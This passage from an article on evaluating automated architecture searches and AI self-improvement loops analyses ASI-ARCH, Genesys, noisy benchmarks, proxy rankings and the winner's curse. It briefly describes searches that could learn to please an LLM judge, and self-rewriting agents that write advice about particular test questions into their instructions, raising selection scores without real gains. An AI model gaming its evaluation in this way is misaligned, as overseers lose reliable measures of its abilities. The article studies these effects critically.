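Finding these faults took experts repeated rounds of work, although AI is reducing the effort required. Epoch used two language models to screen FrontierMath for suspicious problems before mathematicians checked them, and the resulting update addressed errors in 42% of its problems. An engineer who plans to run a test thousands of times could reasonably spend some of the budget auditing it first.

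### A full case: ASI-ARCH

ASI-ARCH, the search for cheaper substitutes for attention, had to deal with all six requirements at once. It worked on linear attention, a family of designs whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The baseline was DeltaNet, a linear-attention design by human researchers. Xu and colleagues kept the cost down by testing in stages:

| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | Testing | Candidates |
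|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 500 questions per benchmark | 1,773 |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | full benchmarks | about 150 |
| Final validation | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 16 full benchmarks | 5 |

Exploration took about 10,000 GPU-hours for 1,773 candidates, or between five and six GPU-hours each. A candidate in the final stage had 65 times as many parameters and trained on 15 times as many tokens as one in the first stage, so it needed nearly 1,000 times as much arithmetic. Running all 1,773 candidates at that scale would have been infeasible.

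The small models scored close to chance. At 20 million parameters, the baseline, DeltaNet, averaged 36.23% over seven multiple-choice benchmarks. Three of the seven offer two options, one offers three and three generally offer four, so DeltaNet did no better than blind guessing, which would average about 36.9%. With 500 questions per benchmark, luck alone moves such an average by about 0.8 points, twice the gap between DeltaNet and its improved successor, Gated DeltaNet (36.60%).

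Some candidates did score above the guessing rate. Among the 105 designs that Xu and colleagues singled out, the best score at 20 million parameters was 40.69%, too high to be explained by a lucky draw of questions. But that design ranked in the middle of the group at 340 million parameters, and the design that led at 340 million had scored 37.03% during exploration, almost exactly the guessing rate.

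The search did not depend on those benchmarks alone. Its fitness metric has three parts:

Fitness = ⅓ [σ(Δloss) + σ(Δbenchmark) + J]

Δloss and Δbenchmark are the candidate's improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and average benchmark score. σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any gain to a value between 0 and 1 and flattens out for large gains. J is the score from an LLM judge, a large language model that grades each design for complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty.

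Including the loss was sensible because it is a graded measure with no guessing floor. Xu and colleagues report a loss at 20 million parameters for 100 of the 105 selected designs, and all 100 have a lower loss than DeltaNet. The system discarded any candidate with a suspiciously low loss because information had probably leaked. The benchmark term ties the score to tasks people might care about, even if it hardly worked at this size.

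The judge scores designs from 1 to 10, and Xu and colleagues set the scale with two examples, DeltaNet at 5 and Gated DeltaNet at 10. They convert a score s to J = (s − 1)/9, so DeltaNet gets 0.44 and Gated DeltaNet gets 1. Each point on the judge's scale accounts for 1/27, or 0.037, of total fitness.

Consider two candidates with assumed values:

| Candidate | Loss term | Benchmark term | Judge | Fitness |
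|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.44 (a mark of 5) | 0.763 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 (a mark of 8) | 0.793 |

Candidate B wins because the language model judge scored its design higher, even though candidate A learned better and answered more questions correctly. If the judge had given B a 7, B's fitness would have been 0.756 and A would have won, so this one score determines which design the search ranks higher.

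Such reversals become more likely as the search goes on because the sigmoid flattens. If σ is the usual logistic curve, a small improvement in loss moves the term only about a fifth as much when the term is at 0.95 as when it is at 0.5. The judge's scale does not flatten this way. Xu and colleagues report that fitness climbed steeply for about 400 candidates and slowed at around 900, although losses and benchmark scores were still improving. They acknowledge that the judge's relative influence grows late in the search. They intended this, to stop any one measurement from dominating and to encourage principled and diverse designs.

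As evidence that the plan worked, the researchers point out that the judge's scores kept rising throughout the run. But those scores would also have risen if the search had merely learned which features the judge scores highly. The researchers also found that about 78% of the selected designs from after the 900th candidate had parents from before it, which they take as a sign that the search was reusing strong earlier work. The same pattern would be expected if the flattened score could no longer lift new designs clearly above old ones. Squashing the score capped the metric, which left the judge to choose among the candidates below the cap.

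Whether that is harmful depends on how well the judge's marks follow real quality, and the scale gives some reason to doubt them. The mark of 10 is also a ceiling, so a design much better than Gated DeltaNet can't score higher than 10. The five marks between DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet are worth 0.185 of total fitness, although the measured difference between the two designs was tiny at 20 million parameters. At 340 million, Gated DeltaNet was clearly ahead on the benchmarks, but at 1.3 billion it averaged 50.46% over 14 tests against DeltaNet's 51.04%. Dropping two of the tests would put Gated DeltaNet back in front, so the reversal may well be noise.

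The judge was supposed to reward efficiency, among other qualities. But in Xu and colleagues' own measurements, the five finalists trained 18 to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 1.4 to 2 times as much memory.

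## How can architectures be compared without training each one at full size?

Every design in ASI-ARCH's final stage trained on the same 15 billion tokens, but the finalists ran more slowly than DeltaNet and so used more GPU time. With equal GPU-hours instead, DeltaNet would have trained on more text than the finalists, and the results might have been different. An engineer who wants a comparison that uses less compute has to choose whether to equalize tokens or GPU time before deciding what to leave out.

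### What to hold equal

The usual candidates are training compute, data, parameters and tuning effort. In an ordinary network the first three hang together, because training takes roughly

C = 6ND

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Fix any two and the third follows. Many new architectures break this link on purpose, by using each parameter several times per token or by using only some of the parameters for any one token.

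Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, ran the best-known test of this kind. The Transformer is the attention-based architecture behind most language models, and researchers had proposed dozens of improvements to it. Narang and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 of them in one codebase and trained each on the same 34 billion tokens. Where they could, they kept either the parameters or the operations close to those of the plain Transformer. Seven of their designs show how much depends on the choice:

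| Design | Parameters (millions) | Operations (trillions) | Steps per second | Early loss | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 223 | 11.1 | 3.50 | 2.182 | 1.838 |
| SwiGLU | 223 | 11.1 | 3.53 | 2.127 | 1.789 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,100 | 11.7 | 3.18 | 2.135 | 1.758 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 232 | 16.3 | 2.24 | 2.227 | 1.821 |
| Funnel Transformer | 223 | 1.9 | 4.30 | 2.288 | 1.918 |
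| Universal Transformer | 84 | 40.0 | 0.88 | 2.406 | 2.053 |
| Block sharing | 65 | 11.1 | 3.91 | 2.497 | 2.164 |

SwiGLU ranks first if the architectures must have equal numbers of parameters, but the Switch Transformer ranks first if they must use roughly equal numbers of operations. SwiGLU changes only a small function inside each layer. The Switch Transformer keeps many versions of one part of each layer and sends each token through just one, so it has five times the parameters for about the same arithmetic.

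Comparing designs at equal training time instead of equal steps can also reverse a result. The mixture of softmaxes, which blends several output distributions, finished with a loss 0.017 lower than the plain Transformer's. But the plain Transformer could have taken 56% more steps in the same time. Its loss fell by about 0.11 with each doubling of training between the early and final measurements. Even at half that rate, the extra steps would have lowered its loss by nearly 0.04, enough to beat the mixture of softmaxes.

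Tuning effort is harder to equalise, because a design can do badly just for want of the right learning rate. Narang and colleagues used the same settings for almost every design, arguing that a useful improvement should not depend on delicate tuning. To check this, they tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one block of layers repeatedly. Only two beat its first result, and the best reduced the early loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still short of the plain Transformer's 2.182. But fixed settings still favour some designs over others. These came from earlier work on the plain Transformer, and two families of variants did so much better with a different optimizer that the researchers made an exception for them. The alternative is to give every design the same number of tuning runs, which multiplies the compute needed for the comparison by that number.

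Most of the modifications brought no meaningful gain. Those that helped were usually small changes, used more parameters or time, or came from the codebase in which the test was run. Winning an evolutionary search evidently did not guarantee a gain under other researchers' conditions. The Evolved Transformer, which came from such a search, had a final loss of 1.863, worse than the plain design's. It also did far worse at summarising articles, although it scored higher on a set of language-understanding tasks.

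### Reporting a trade-off

Engineers can report the Pareto front instead of naming a single winner. The front contains every design that no other design beats, where one design beats another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. When the designs in the table above are judged by parameters, operations and final loss, the plain Transformer is not on the front because SwiGLU has the same number of parameters and operations but a lower loss. SwiGLU also beats the mixture of softmaxes. The other five designs are on the front.

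The Universal Transformer is on the front only because it has a lower loss than the one design smaller than it. Few people would want it, because it needs nearly four times as many operations as the plain Transformer. A design on the front is the best available for some set of priorities, even if no one has those priorities.

*Neural Architecture Search as Multiobjective Optimization Benchmarks* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) treats all of architecture search this way. Its objectives include prediction error, parameters, operations, and the delay and energy use on a particular device. The common alternative is a weighted sum of the measures, which fixes the trade-off in advance. For example, the Switch Transformer's final loss is 0.031 lower than SwiGLU's, but it has 0.877 billion more parameters. SwiGLU therefore ranks first if the penalty is above 0.035 per billion parameters, and the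 Switch Transformer ranks first if it is smaller.

A Pareto front postpones that choice but weakens selection, because it does not rank the designs on it. If 100 designs have unrelated scores on two measures, about five will be on the front. With three measures, about 14 will be.

### Counting agreements between two rankings

Whatever the engineer holds equal, full-size training is usually too expensive, so the search ranks candidates with something cheaper. Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, measures how well the cheap ranking matches the true one:

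τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Suppose the true order of five designs, from best to worst, is A B C D E, and a test that uses little compute gives B A C E D. Five designs make ten pairs. The two orders differ on A and B and on D and E, and they match on the other eight pairs, so Kendall's τ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Although τ is fairly high, the test ranks B above A, the best design. A search that keeps only the top design would discard A, but it would keep A if it sent the top two on to a test that uses more compute.

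If there are no ties, τ equals 2p − 1, where p is the share of pairs ordered correctly, so it is easy to compare with the decision accuracy in the previous section. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to a τ of 0.6, and 50%, which is what guessing would achieve, corresponds to a τ of zero.

### Cheap substitutes

The simplest way to save compute is to stop training early. Narang and colleagues measured early loss after one eighth of the full run. For the seven designs in the table, it orders 19 of the 21 pairs the same way as the final loss, which gives a τ of 0.81. But one of the two misordered pairs affects which design ranks first, since SwiGLU leads early and the Switch Transformer leads at the end. In the other, the mixture of softmaxes starts behind the plain Transformer and finishes ahead of it. Short runs favour designs that learn quickly, so a search that relies on them will select for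 fast early learning.

Comparing designs as smaller models also reduces the compute needed. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the 2021 study with 19 newer modifications and tighter controls. They gave every design the same data and settings and kept the number of operations within 0.13% of the baseline's. At 1.2 billion parameters, only two modifications were clearly better than the baseline after a correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers then trained some of the designs again with 3 billion parameters.

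Seven modifications that had scored above the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters finished training at 3 billion, and all seven were still above it. The larger baseline was a single run, but the margins of 0.9 to 1.7 points are probably too big for one unlucky run to explain. The ranking among the seven changed, and the design that came first at 1.2 billion came sixth at 3 billion. Of the 21 pairs, 14 reversed their order and seven kept it, which gives a τ of −0.33. With so few designs, that is not clearly different from zero.

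If the baseline and two bad modifications are added to the comparison, τ rises to 0.38, because all three rank at the bottom at both small and large size. The small-model test is no better than before at choosing among good designs. A rank correlation measured over a whole population can therefore overstate how useful a proxy is. Easy comparisons between good and bad designs raise the correlation, but an advanced search mostly makes hard comparisons among good designs.

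Some designs do well at a small size but fail at a larger one. HybridNorm, one of the two clear winners at 1.2 billion parameters, broke down at 3 billion in all three attempts, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500. It rescales activations after part of each layer rather than before, which can let their variance grow with depth. Zhao and colleagues think the smaller model's 24 layers kept this growth within bounds and the larger model's 28 did not. Different settings might have prevented the failure, but HybridNorm's score at the smaller size did not predict it.

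Weight sharing avoids training candidates separately. The engineer trains one large network that contains every candidate as a part, then scores each candidate using the weights it inherits. If a design has two positions and three possible operations for each, nine candidates can share six sets of weights. But each set is a compromise among three pairings, so a pair of operations that would be excellent if trained alone may look ordinary. Elsken and colleagues note in their survey that shared weights can badly underestimate the best architectures, and that it was unclear whether the resulting scores ranked architectures correctly.

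A learned predictor is a model that estimates a design's score from a description of the design. The engineer fits it to designs that have already been trained, then uses it on designs that nobody has trained. Lu and colleagues describe NAS-Bench-301, in which predictors fitted to about 60,000 trained examples cover more than 10²¹ possible image classifiers. Such predictors interpolate, so they are least trustworthy for designs unlike any they were fitted to, which are exactly the designs a successful search is supposed to find.

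The scores that take the least compute require no training. In *Neural Architecture Search without Training* (2021), Joseph Mellor and colleagues fed a small batch of images to an untrained network and recorded which units switched on for each image, as a string of ones and zeros. If two images produce nearly the same string, the network will probably have trouble telling them apart. The score is the logarithm of the determinant of a matrix whose entries count the units on which each pair of images agrees. For two images and four units, the determinant is 16 − a², where a is the number of units on which the images agree. The determinant is 7 if they agree on three units and 15 if they agree on one, so the network with less agreement scores higher.

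This takes seconds, but the score doesn't depend on the correct answers or on anything that happens in training. It also tends to rise with the number of units, so it may not do more than measure size. With agreement on half the units, the determinant is 16 − 4 = 12 for four units and 64 − 16 = 48 for eight. Later comparisons, including one by Colin White and colleagues in 2022, found that counting parameters or operations was surprisingly competitive with scores of this type. A score that mostly tracks size adds little to a search that already holds parameters equal.

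### Why rankings cross

A small-scale ranking can be wrong even if the measurement is perfect. Loss often falls with compute along a curve of the form

L(C) = E + A / C^α

where E is a floor that the loss approaches, A sets the starting height, and α sets how fast the loss falls. Take two invented designs with the same floor of 2. Design X has A = 1.0 and α = 0.10, and design Y has A = 1.2 and α = 0.15. Compute is in multiples of the cheap test:

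| Compute | Loss of X | Loss of Y | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.200 | X |
| 10 | 2.794 | 2.850 | X |
| 100 | 2.631 | 2.601 | Y |
| 1,000 | 2.501 | 2.426 | Y |

The curves cross where C^0.05 = 1.2, at about 38 times the compute of the low-compute test. ASI-ARCH's final stage used nearly 1,000 times the compute of its first, so it would have eliminated a design like Y long before Y's advantage appeared. Repeating the low-compute test would not help, because X is better at that size. Testing at two sizes might help, because Y's deficit shrinks from 0.200 in the first row to 0.056 in the second.

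*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), by Yi Tay and colleagues, compared ten families of designs and found that the best one varied with model size. Zhao and colleagues report that the models ranged from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and they also conclude from the study that a design's loss may be a poor guide to its results on tasks.

Their own, more extreme example replaces softmax, the step that makes attention weights sum to one, with a function that handles each weight separately. The modified design's loss was only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its average accuracy on 12 tests was 16 points lower. Loss is a good graded measure when candidates are similar, and in Narang and colleagues' study it had rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.87 with results on three tasks. But a design that has lost a particular skill can still have a low loss if it predicts ordinary text well.

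### How often small experiments choose correctly

The most careful measurement of this is for a related problem, choosing training data. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models: 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. It measured decision accuracy over all 300 pairs of datasets, taking the true order of each pair from the largest models' accuracy, averaged over ten tests and three full runs.

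Models with 150 million parameters picked the better dataset about 80% of the time. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size, and a 150-million-parameter run needs only about 2% of the compute of a full-size run. This makes small runs very useful for discarding bad datasets, but they still put about 60 of the 300 pairs in the wrong order. The error rate also varies by task. One set of easy science questions gave good predictions with a hundred-thousandth of the compute, while results on a set of yes-or-no questions were barely predictable.

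Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting curves to results from several small sizes and extrapolating. In principle, this can detect a crossing, which a ranking at one size cannot. None of the eight made better decisions than the simple ranking for the same compute, probably because small errors in the fitted slopes grow over a long extrapolation. Better methods may still beat the ranking, because the researchers often saw the curves cross.

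Magnusson and colleagues also used the probability that small models assigned to the right answer to predict how often large models would be right. The bits-per-byte results in the previous section didn't test this, because they compared small and large models on the same graded measure. Using the probability raised the share of correct choices from about chance to 80% on two programming tests, but it barely helped on two mathematics tests.

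All these models share one architecture, so their curves may have more similar slopes than those of unrelated designs. The 80% figure could well be too optimistic for architecture search.

### Genesys

Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025), in *Language Modeling by Language Models*, built a search around the idea that cheap tests are good at rejecting designs and bad at choosing a winner. Their system, Genesys, started from five human designs, including the Transformer and Mamba2, a design that processes text with a compact running memory. Language models proposed changes, reviewed one another's proposals and wrote the code. The fitness of a design a is its average result over M tasks and K model sizes:

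F(a) = (1 / MK) Σᵢ Σⱼ Perf(a, task i, size j)

Averaging over sizes gives an advantage to designs that keep working as they grow. Testing every design at every size would cost too much, so the system trained fewer designs at each larger size:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Designs | Estimated GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.7 billion | 1,000 | 967 |
| 31 million | 1.2 billion | 400 | 777 |
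| 70 million | 2.1 billion | 150 | 669 |
| 125 million | 2.5 billion | 40 | 780 |
| 350 million | 50 billion | 5 | – |

The first four stages each took about the same number of GPU-hours. Training all 1,000 designs at 125 million parameters would have taken about 19,500 GPU-hours, six times as many as those four stages combined. The system allowed more tests at the larger sizes only as tests at the smaller sizes finished, so early designs could not use up all the larger tests. It created new designs mainly from those that had scored well at several sizes, and ran further tests mainly on those that had scored well at only a few.

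The formula ranks designs fairly only if each has a result at every size, which staged testing deliberately prevents. Suppose one design has been tested only at 14 million parameters and scores 50%, while another scores 49% at that size and 55% at 70 million. The second averages 52% and ranks higher, although it scored lower at the only size where both were tested. A search can avoid this by comparing each result with that of a reference model of the same size.

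Genesys kept data equal across designs but matched their parameter counts only roughly. An automatic tuner adjusted the number and width of the layers until a design was within 20% of the reference Transformer's size, so one candidate could be up to 50% larger than another. The system stopped a design for slowness only if each step took around ten times as long as the reference's.

The fitness metric did guide the search. Over the first 500 designs, average fitness in the population rose by 5.9 points, against 1.7 points when the system chose parents at random. But the system was selecting for this metric, so the comparison at larger sizes matters more. In that comparison, Cheng and colleagues tested their five best designs against five human ones. An evolved design came first on seven of nine tests at 125 million parameters and on six of nine at 350 million. If the two groups were equally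 good, six or more wins would happen about a quarter of the time.

The averages are also inconclusive. At 125 million parameters, the five evolved designs averaged 57.0% and the human designs 56.8%. At 350 million, the human designs led, 60.8% to 60.2%. The best evolved design beat the Transformer by 0.03 points, a negligible margin. Genesys found designs that perform about as well as good human ones, which is impressive for a program that wrote its own code, but it did not show that they are better.

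These results also provide a small test of whether smaller models can stand in for larger ones. The larger runs used less than six times the compute of the smaller ones, yet only 33 of the 45 pairs among the ten designs kept their order, for a τ of 0.47. The design that ranked first at 125 million parameters ranked fifth at 350 million. Random variation in the scores probably caused some of these reversals, since several designs had very similar scores.

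### Predicting a score before running the candidate

Even 14-million-parameter models take time to train, so Cheng and colleagues tested whether a design's components could predict its fitness. Their predictor used only the components' names to sort designs into four fitness levels. On 212 designs not used in training, it was right 62% of the time, compared with 55% for always choosing the most common level. It identified none of the eight designs in the top level, which were too rare to affect its accuracy much. Ratings from the language models that reviewed the proposals were no more useful, with almost no correlation with fitness among accepted designs.

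In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (October 2026), Darzi, Balija and He tried prediction on agent programs instead. The search started with a simple coding agent, made up of a prompt and a loop that writes a solution, runs the tests and retries once. At each step, a language model proposed eight edits to the agent's code. The predictor scored all eight before any ran, and the system tested only the highest-scoring one.

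The predictor is a weighted sum of nine numbers. One is the share of tasks that the parent agent solves. The other eight summarise the text of the edit. A standard model turns the edit into 1,536 numbers, and a random projection compresses these to eight. To set the weights, each run first tested 96 edits, four times each on 16 tasks. The weights then stayed fixed for 24 steps of search.

Darzi and colleagues compared this with the rule from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a relative of the Darwin Gödel Machine that chooses parents by the record of their descendants. For each agent with s successes and f failures in its line, the rule draws a random number from a distribution with mean

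(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

and expands the agent with the highest draw. An agent whose line has solved 40 of 48 tasks has a mean of 41/50, or 82%. A new edit has no record at all, so its mean is 50% whatever its code contains, and this is the gap that the predictor tries to fill.

Both methods had the same number of task evaluations, 8,496 on HumanEval+ (short Python problems) and 9,280 on Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages). The predictor spent more than 80% of its share on calibration and could test only 24 new agents during the search. The Huxley-Gödel rule could test 176 and 144. The table gives the percentage of held-out tasks solved by the agent that each method finally chose, averaged over 12 runs:

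| Method | Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 82.3 | 57.4 | 81.2 | 22.0 |
| Best calibration edit | 85.1 | 60.6 | 82.8 | 24.2 |
| Parent's solve rate only | 85.3 | 60.4 | 84.2 | 23.0 |
| Huxley-Gödel rule | 86.5 | 64.0 | 85.1 | 25.7 |
| Predictor with edit text | 86.6 | 65.2 | 87.0 | 28.4 |

The predictor has the highest average in every column, but its lead over the Huxley-Gödel rule is small. On HumanEval+ with GPT-4o, the lead is 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 4.7, so the true difference could be zero. With Sonnet 4.5, the two methods tie. The evidence that the text of an edit contains useful information is somewhat stronger. In the same GPT-4o setting, the full predictor beat the version that used only the parent's solve rate by 2.8 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 5.0. At the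 first step, when all eight edits have the same parent, the full predictor's choices beat the other version's by 1.7 to 3.0 points across the four settings.

These gains come from a weak predictor, whose scores had rank correlations of only 0.18 to 0.34 with the measured results of calibration edits. That can be enough for a first filter. If scores follow a bell curve, a predictor with a correlation of 0.3 gains about 0.4 standard deviations over random choice when it picks the best of eight candidates. The budgets were equal only in task evaluations. The predictor's method needed more proposals from the language model, which also take compute.

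A longer search would spread the work of calibration over more steps, but it would also take the agents further from the edits that set the weights, all of which changed either the starting agent or one of its immediate children. Twenty-four steps are too few to tell whether the predictor would stay useful in a longer search or would need repeated calibration on new edits.

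## How much of the winner's lead is luck?

A search picks its winner by comparing scores, and every score contains some error. Darzi and colleagues ran each of their agent searches twelve times, which let them observe part of that error. Every run began with the same agent, yet its held-out score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.2 to 2.8 points. The predictor's average lead over the Huxley-Gödel rule was only 0.1 to 2.7 points, so a single run of each method could easily have reversed their order.

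### Where the error comes from

Some of the error comes from the choice of questions. A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers might have written, and a candidate may happen to do better on that sample than it would on others. Training adds more error because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. An agent built around a frozen model skips training, but the model generates text partly at random, which is why Darzi and colleagues' starting agent did not always get the same score.

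The grader can also be wrong. An LLM judge may give a design 7 on one reading and 8 on the next, and a scoring program may contain a bug. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task whose scoring script crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed. Repeated grading averages out random variation in a judge's scores, but it does not correct a bug or a judge's consistent preference. Similarly, adding test questions does not correct for a lucky training run.

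The error from the questions is the easiest to calculate. If a candidate's true success rate is p and the test has n questions, the standard error of its score is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and the score lands within one standard error of the true rate about two thirds of the time. At 32% correct on 500 questions this is √(0.32 × 0.68 / 500), or about 2.1 points. These numbers fit the first stage of ASI-ARCH, where the tests had 500 questions each and Xu and colleagues, in one comparison, give the DeltaNet baseline an average of 32.05% over eight of them. If the eight errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 2.1 / √8, or about 0.74 points. Halving that would take four times as many questions.

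### The best of 1,773

An observed score is the true score plus an error, which averages zero for a candidate chosen in advance. The highest-scoring candidate's error averages more than zero, because candidates with lucky errors are more likely to finish first. This bias is called the winner's curse, and it grows as the search scores more candidates.

In the extreme case, every candidate is equally good and the winner's whole lead is error. If the errors follow a bell curve, a group of 1,773 candidates should contain about one score more than 3.26 standard errors above the average. The highest score in the group will on average be slightly higher than that, at 3.4 standard errors above the average.

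| Equally good candidates | Expected lead of the best, in standard errors | Lead in points, at 0.74 per standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.9 |
| 1,773 | 3.40 | 2.5 |

ASI-ARCH scored 1,773 candidates, so even if they had all been no better than the baseline, luck alone could have given the top scorer a 2.5-point lead. The candidates did differ in quality, and the best small model among the designs ASI-ARCH singled out led DeltaNet by 4.5 points on a slightly different average of seven benchmarks. Luck with the benchmark questions probably doesn't explain all of that lead, but it could explain more than half.

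Candidates usually answer the same questions, so a hard set lowers all their scores together and the comparison between them is more precise than the separate scores. Only the questions that one candidate gets right and the other gets wrong add error to the difference. If that happens on 10% of 500 questions, the difference between two similar candidates has a standard error of √(0.10 / 500), or 1.4 points, against 3.0 if each had answered its own set. Variation between training runs, however, adds error. If retraining moved a candidate's eight-test average by 0.7 points, the combined error would be about 1.0 point and the luckiest of 1,773 candidates would lead by about 3.5 points.

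### Shrinking the lead

An engineer can correct for the curse on average. If true scores and errors both follow bell curves, then

expected true lead = observed lead × (variance of true scores / variance of observed scores)

where the lead is over the average candidate. Suppose the observed scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 point and the standard error is 0.74. The observed variance is 1.00, error accounts for 0.74² = 0.55 of it, and real differences account for the remaining 0.45. A winner that leads the average by 2.5 points should then turn out to be about 1.1 points better. Animal breeders use the same formula to predict how much of a prize cow's advantage her calves will inherit.

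Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested a version of this rule on Qwen language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each generation, the model writes four new versions, and the program scores them on a small set of questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. Hu and Tang also scored every version on 600 other questions to find out how good it really was. With 16 selection questions, the winner's real lead over its generation was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead. Shrinking the measured leads by an amount estimated from scores the program already had reduced the average overstatement from 5.0 points to at most 0.6.

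When all candidates' scores are equally noisy, shrinkage changes the size of a lead but not the ranking. One agent that Srikanth and colleagues evolved had acquired a rule to guard against lucky scores by penalising each candidate by its distance from the median of the leading group. They replayed the rule on the agent's past runs and found that it had never changed the agent's choice. Shrinkage matters when deciding whether to adopt a winner at all, or when some candidates have taken more tests than others.

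That decision is harder when most changes are harmful, as Hu and Tang found they usually are. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4 to 39% of further rewrites improved on the current version. If a change lowers the true score by 2 points, and the difference is measured with a standard error of 2 points, the change will look like an improvement about one time in six. In those cases it will appear to gain about 1 point on average. A search that keeps whatever scores better will then record a gain even though its candidate has become worse.

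The errors accumulated over whole runs. With 16 selection questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on the held-out ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In one setting, sorting banking queries, the 16-question score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

### ASI-ARCH's finalists on new benchmarks

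Xu and colleagues trained their five finalists at 1.3 billion parameters and tested them on the benchmarks that had guided the search and on six new ones. The table shows each design's gain over DeltaNet in points of average accuracy, with the human-designed Mamba2 for comparison.

| Design | Eight familiar tests | Six new tests |
|---|---|---|
| PathGateFusionNet | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| ContentSharpRouter | +0.68 | +0.45 |
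| FusionGatedFIRNet | +1.52 | +0.25 |
| HierGateNet | +0.83 | +0.66 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | −0.02 | +0.19 |
| Average of the five | +0.77 | +0.29 |
| Mamba2 | +0.71 | −0.13 |

The best design on the familiar tests comes third of the five on the new ones. Xu and colleagues conclude from the positive average that the gains "are not artifacts of overfitting to the exploration benchmarks". Someone who expects a winner's curse would instead attribute the drop from 0.77 to 0.29, more than half of the original gain, to selection.

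The drop is weaker evidence of inflation than it looks. The finalists were trained from scratch at the larger size, so lucky training runs from the early stages could not carry over, though a fit to the tests used in those stages could. Mamba2, which this search did not select, dropped by even more. Most of the finalists' apparent drop comes from a difference of one or two questions on one new test, a reading exam called QA4MRE. It evidently has only 120 questions, since all the scores on it are whole multiples of 1/120. DeltaNet answered 48 correctly and each finalist answered 46 or 47. Without that test, the average gain on the new benchmarks would be 0.61 points, not far below the 0.77.

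But the same noise weakens Xu and colleagues' case, since a gain of 0.29 points on tests this imprecise doesn't show that the finalists are better at anything new. The headline gain of 0.97 points across all 14 tests also comes from the best of five designs. The average gain for the five was 0.56 points, compared with 0.34 for Mamba2.

Training each model several times would help separate luck from real improvement. All the gains in the table are measured from the same DeltaNet score, so if DeltaNet had an unlucky run, every gain is too high, and averaging over the five finalists doesn't remove that error. Suppose retraining shifts a model's average by about 0.5 points. With one run of each model, the finalists' average gain of 0.77 points would have a standard error of 0.55 from training alone, so the gain would be only 1.4 times its error. Five runs of each would cut the error to 0.24,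 and the same gain would be hard to dismiss as luck. There is some reason to doubt the baseline, because Xu and colleagues give DeltaNet's loss at 20 million parameters as 4.57 in one comparison and 4.39 in another. The set-up may have changed in between, but the difference is about as large as the improvement of a typical selected design.

The researchers repeated the search in two shorter runs of 120 results each, and the best fitness followed a similar path both times. This is useful evidence that the program works reliably, but it doesn't show that the winners are better, because each run also selects for lucky scores. More training runs wouldn't reveal whether the finalists are fitted to the questions used in the search. Checking that requires new tests with far more than 120 questions.

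### Using one test many times

A search that reuses its test can raise scores on that test without improving performance elsewhere. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an extreme case in 2015, in which someone who knows nothing submits random answers to a yes-or-no test and uses the scores to combine them. With 500 questions and 100 random answer sheets, reversing every sheet that scores below 50% and taking the majority answer to each question gives a score of about 64%, but the same method would score 50% on new questions.

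Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is a leaderboard that publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a related method in the same year. The analyst works on training data and receives a result from the held-out data only when it differs noticeably from the training result, and even then with noise added. Both methods keep held-out data useful for longer by revealing less about it. This is a serious drawback in an evolutionary search, because selection works on the small gains that these methods hide.

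In practice, heavy reuse of a test set has sometimes done less harm than this suggests. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had tuned models on for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then tested existing models on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models stayed in almost the same order.

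The most recent models lost the least accuracy on the new images, whereas they should have lost the most if years of tuning had merely fitted the old ones. Each point of accuracy gained on the old test corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones. Recht and colleagues therefore think that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool, the models' accuracies almost exactly matched those on the original ImageNet test.

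This supports using a large test to tell good designs from bad ones, but it helps less with choosing between leaders. The ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83% on the original test, so most pairs were easy to order. At the top, the first-placed model dropped to third and the fourth rose to first, and both scored 72.2% on the new images. The old benchmarks also had thousands of images, while Hu and Tang's worst results came from tests of 16 questions. The image results may not carry over to agents, because a search that edits instructions can write advice about particular test questions into the candidate, whereas an architecture search can exploit a test only through its choice of design, since each network learns its weights from separate data.

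### Publishing the best variant

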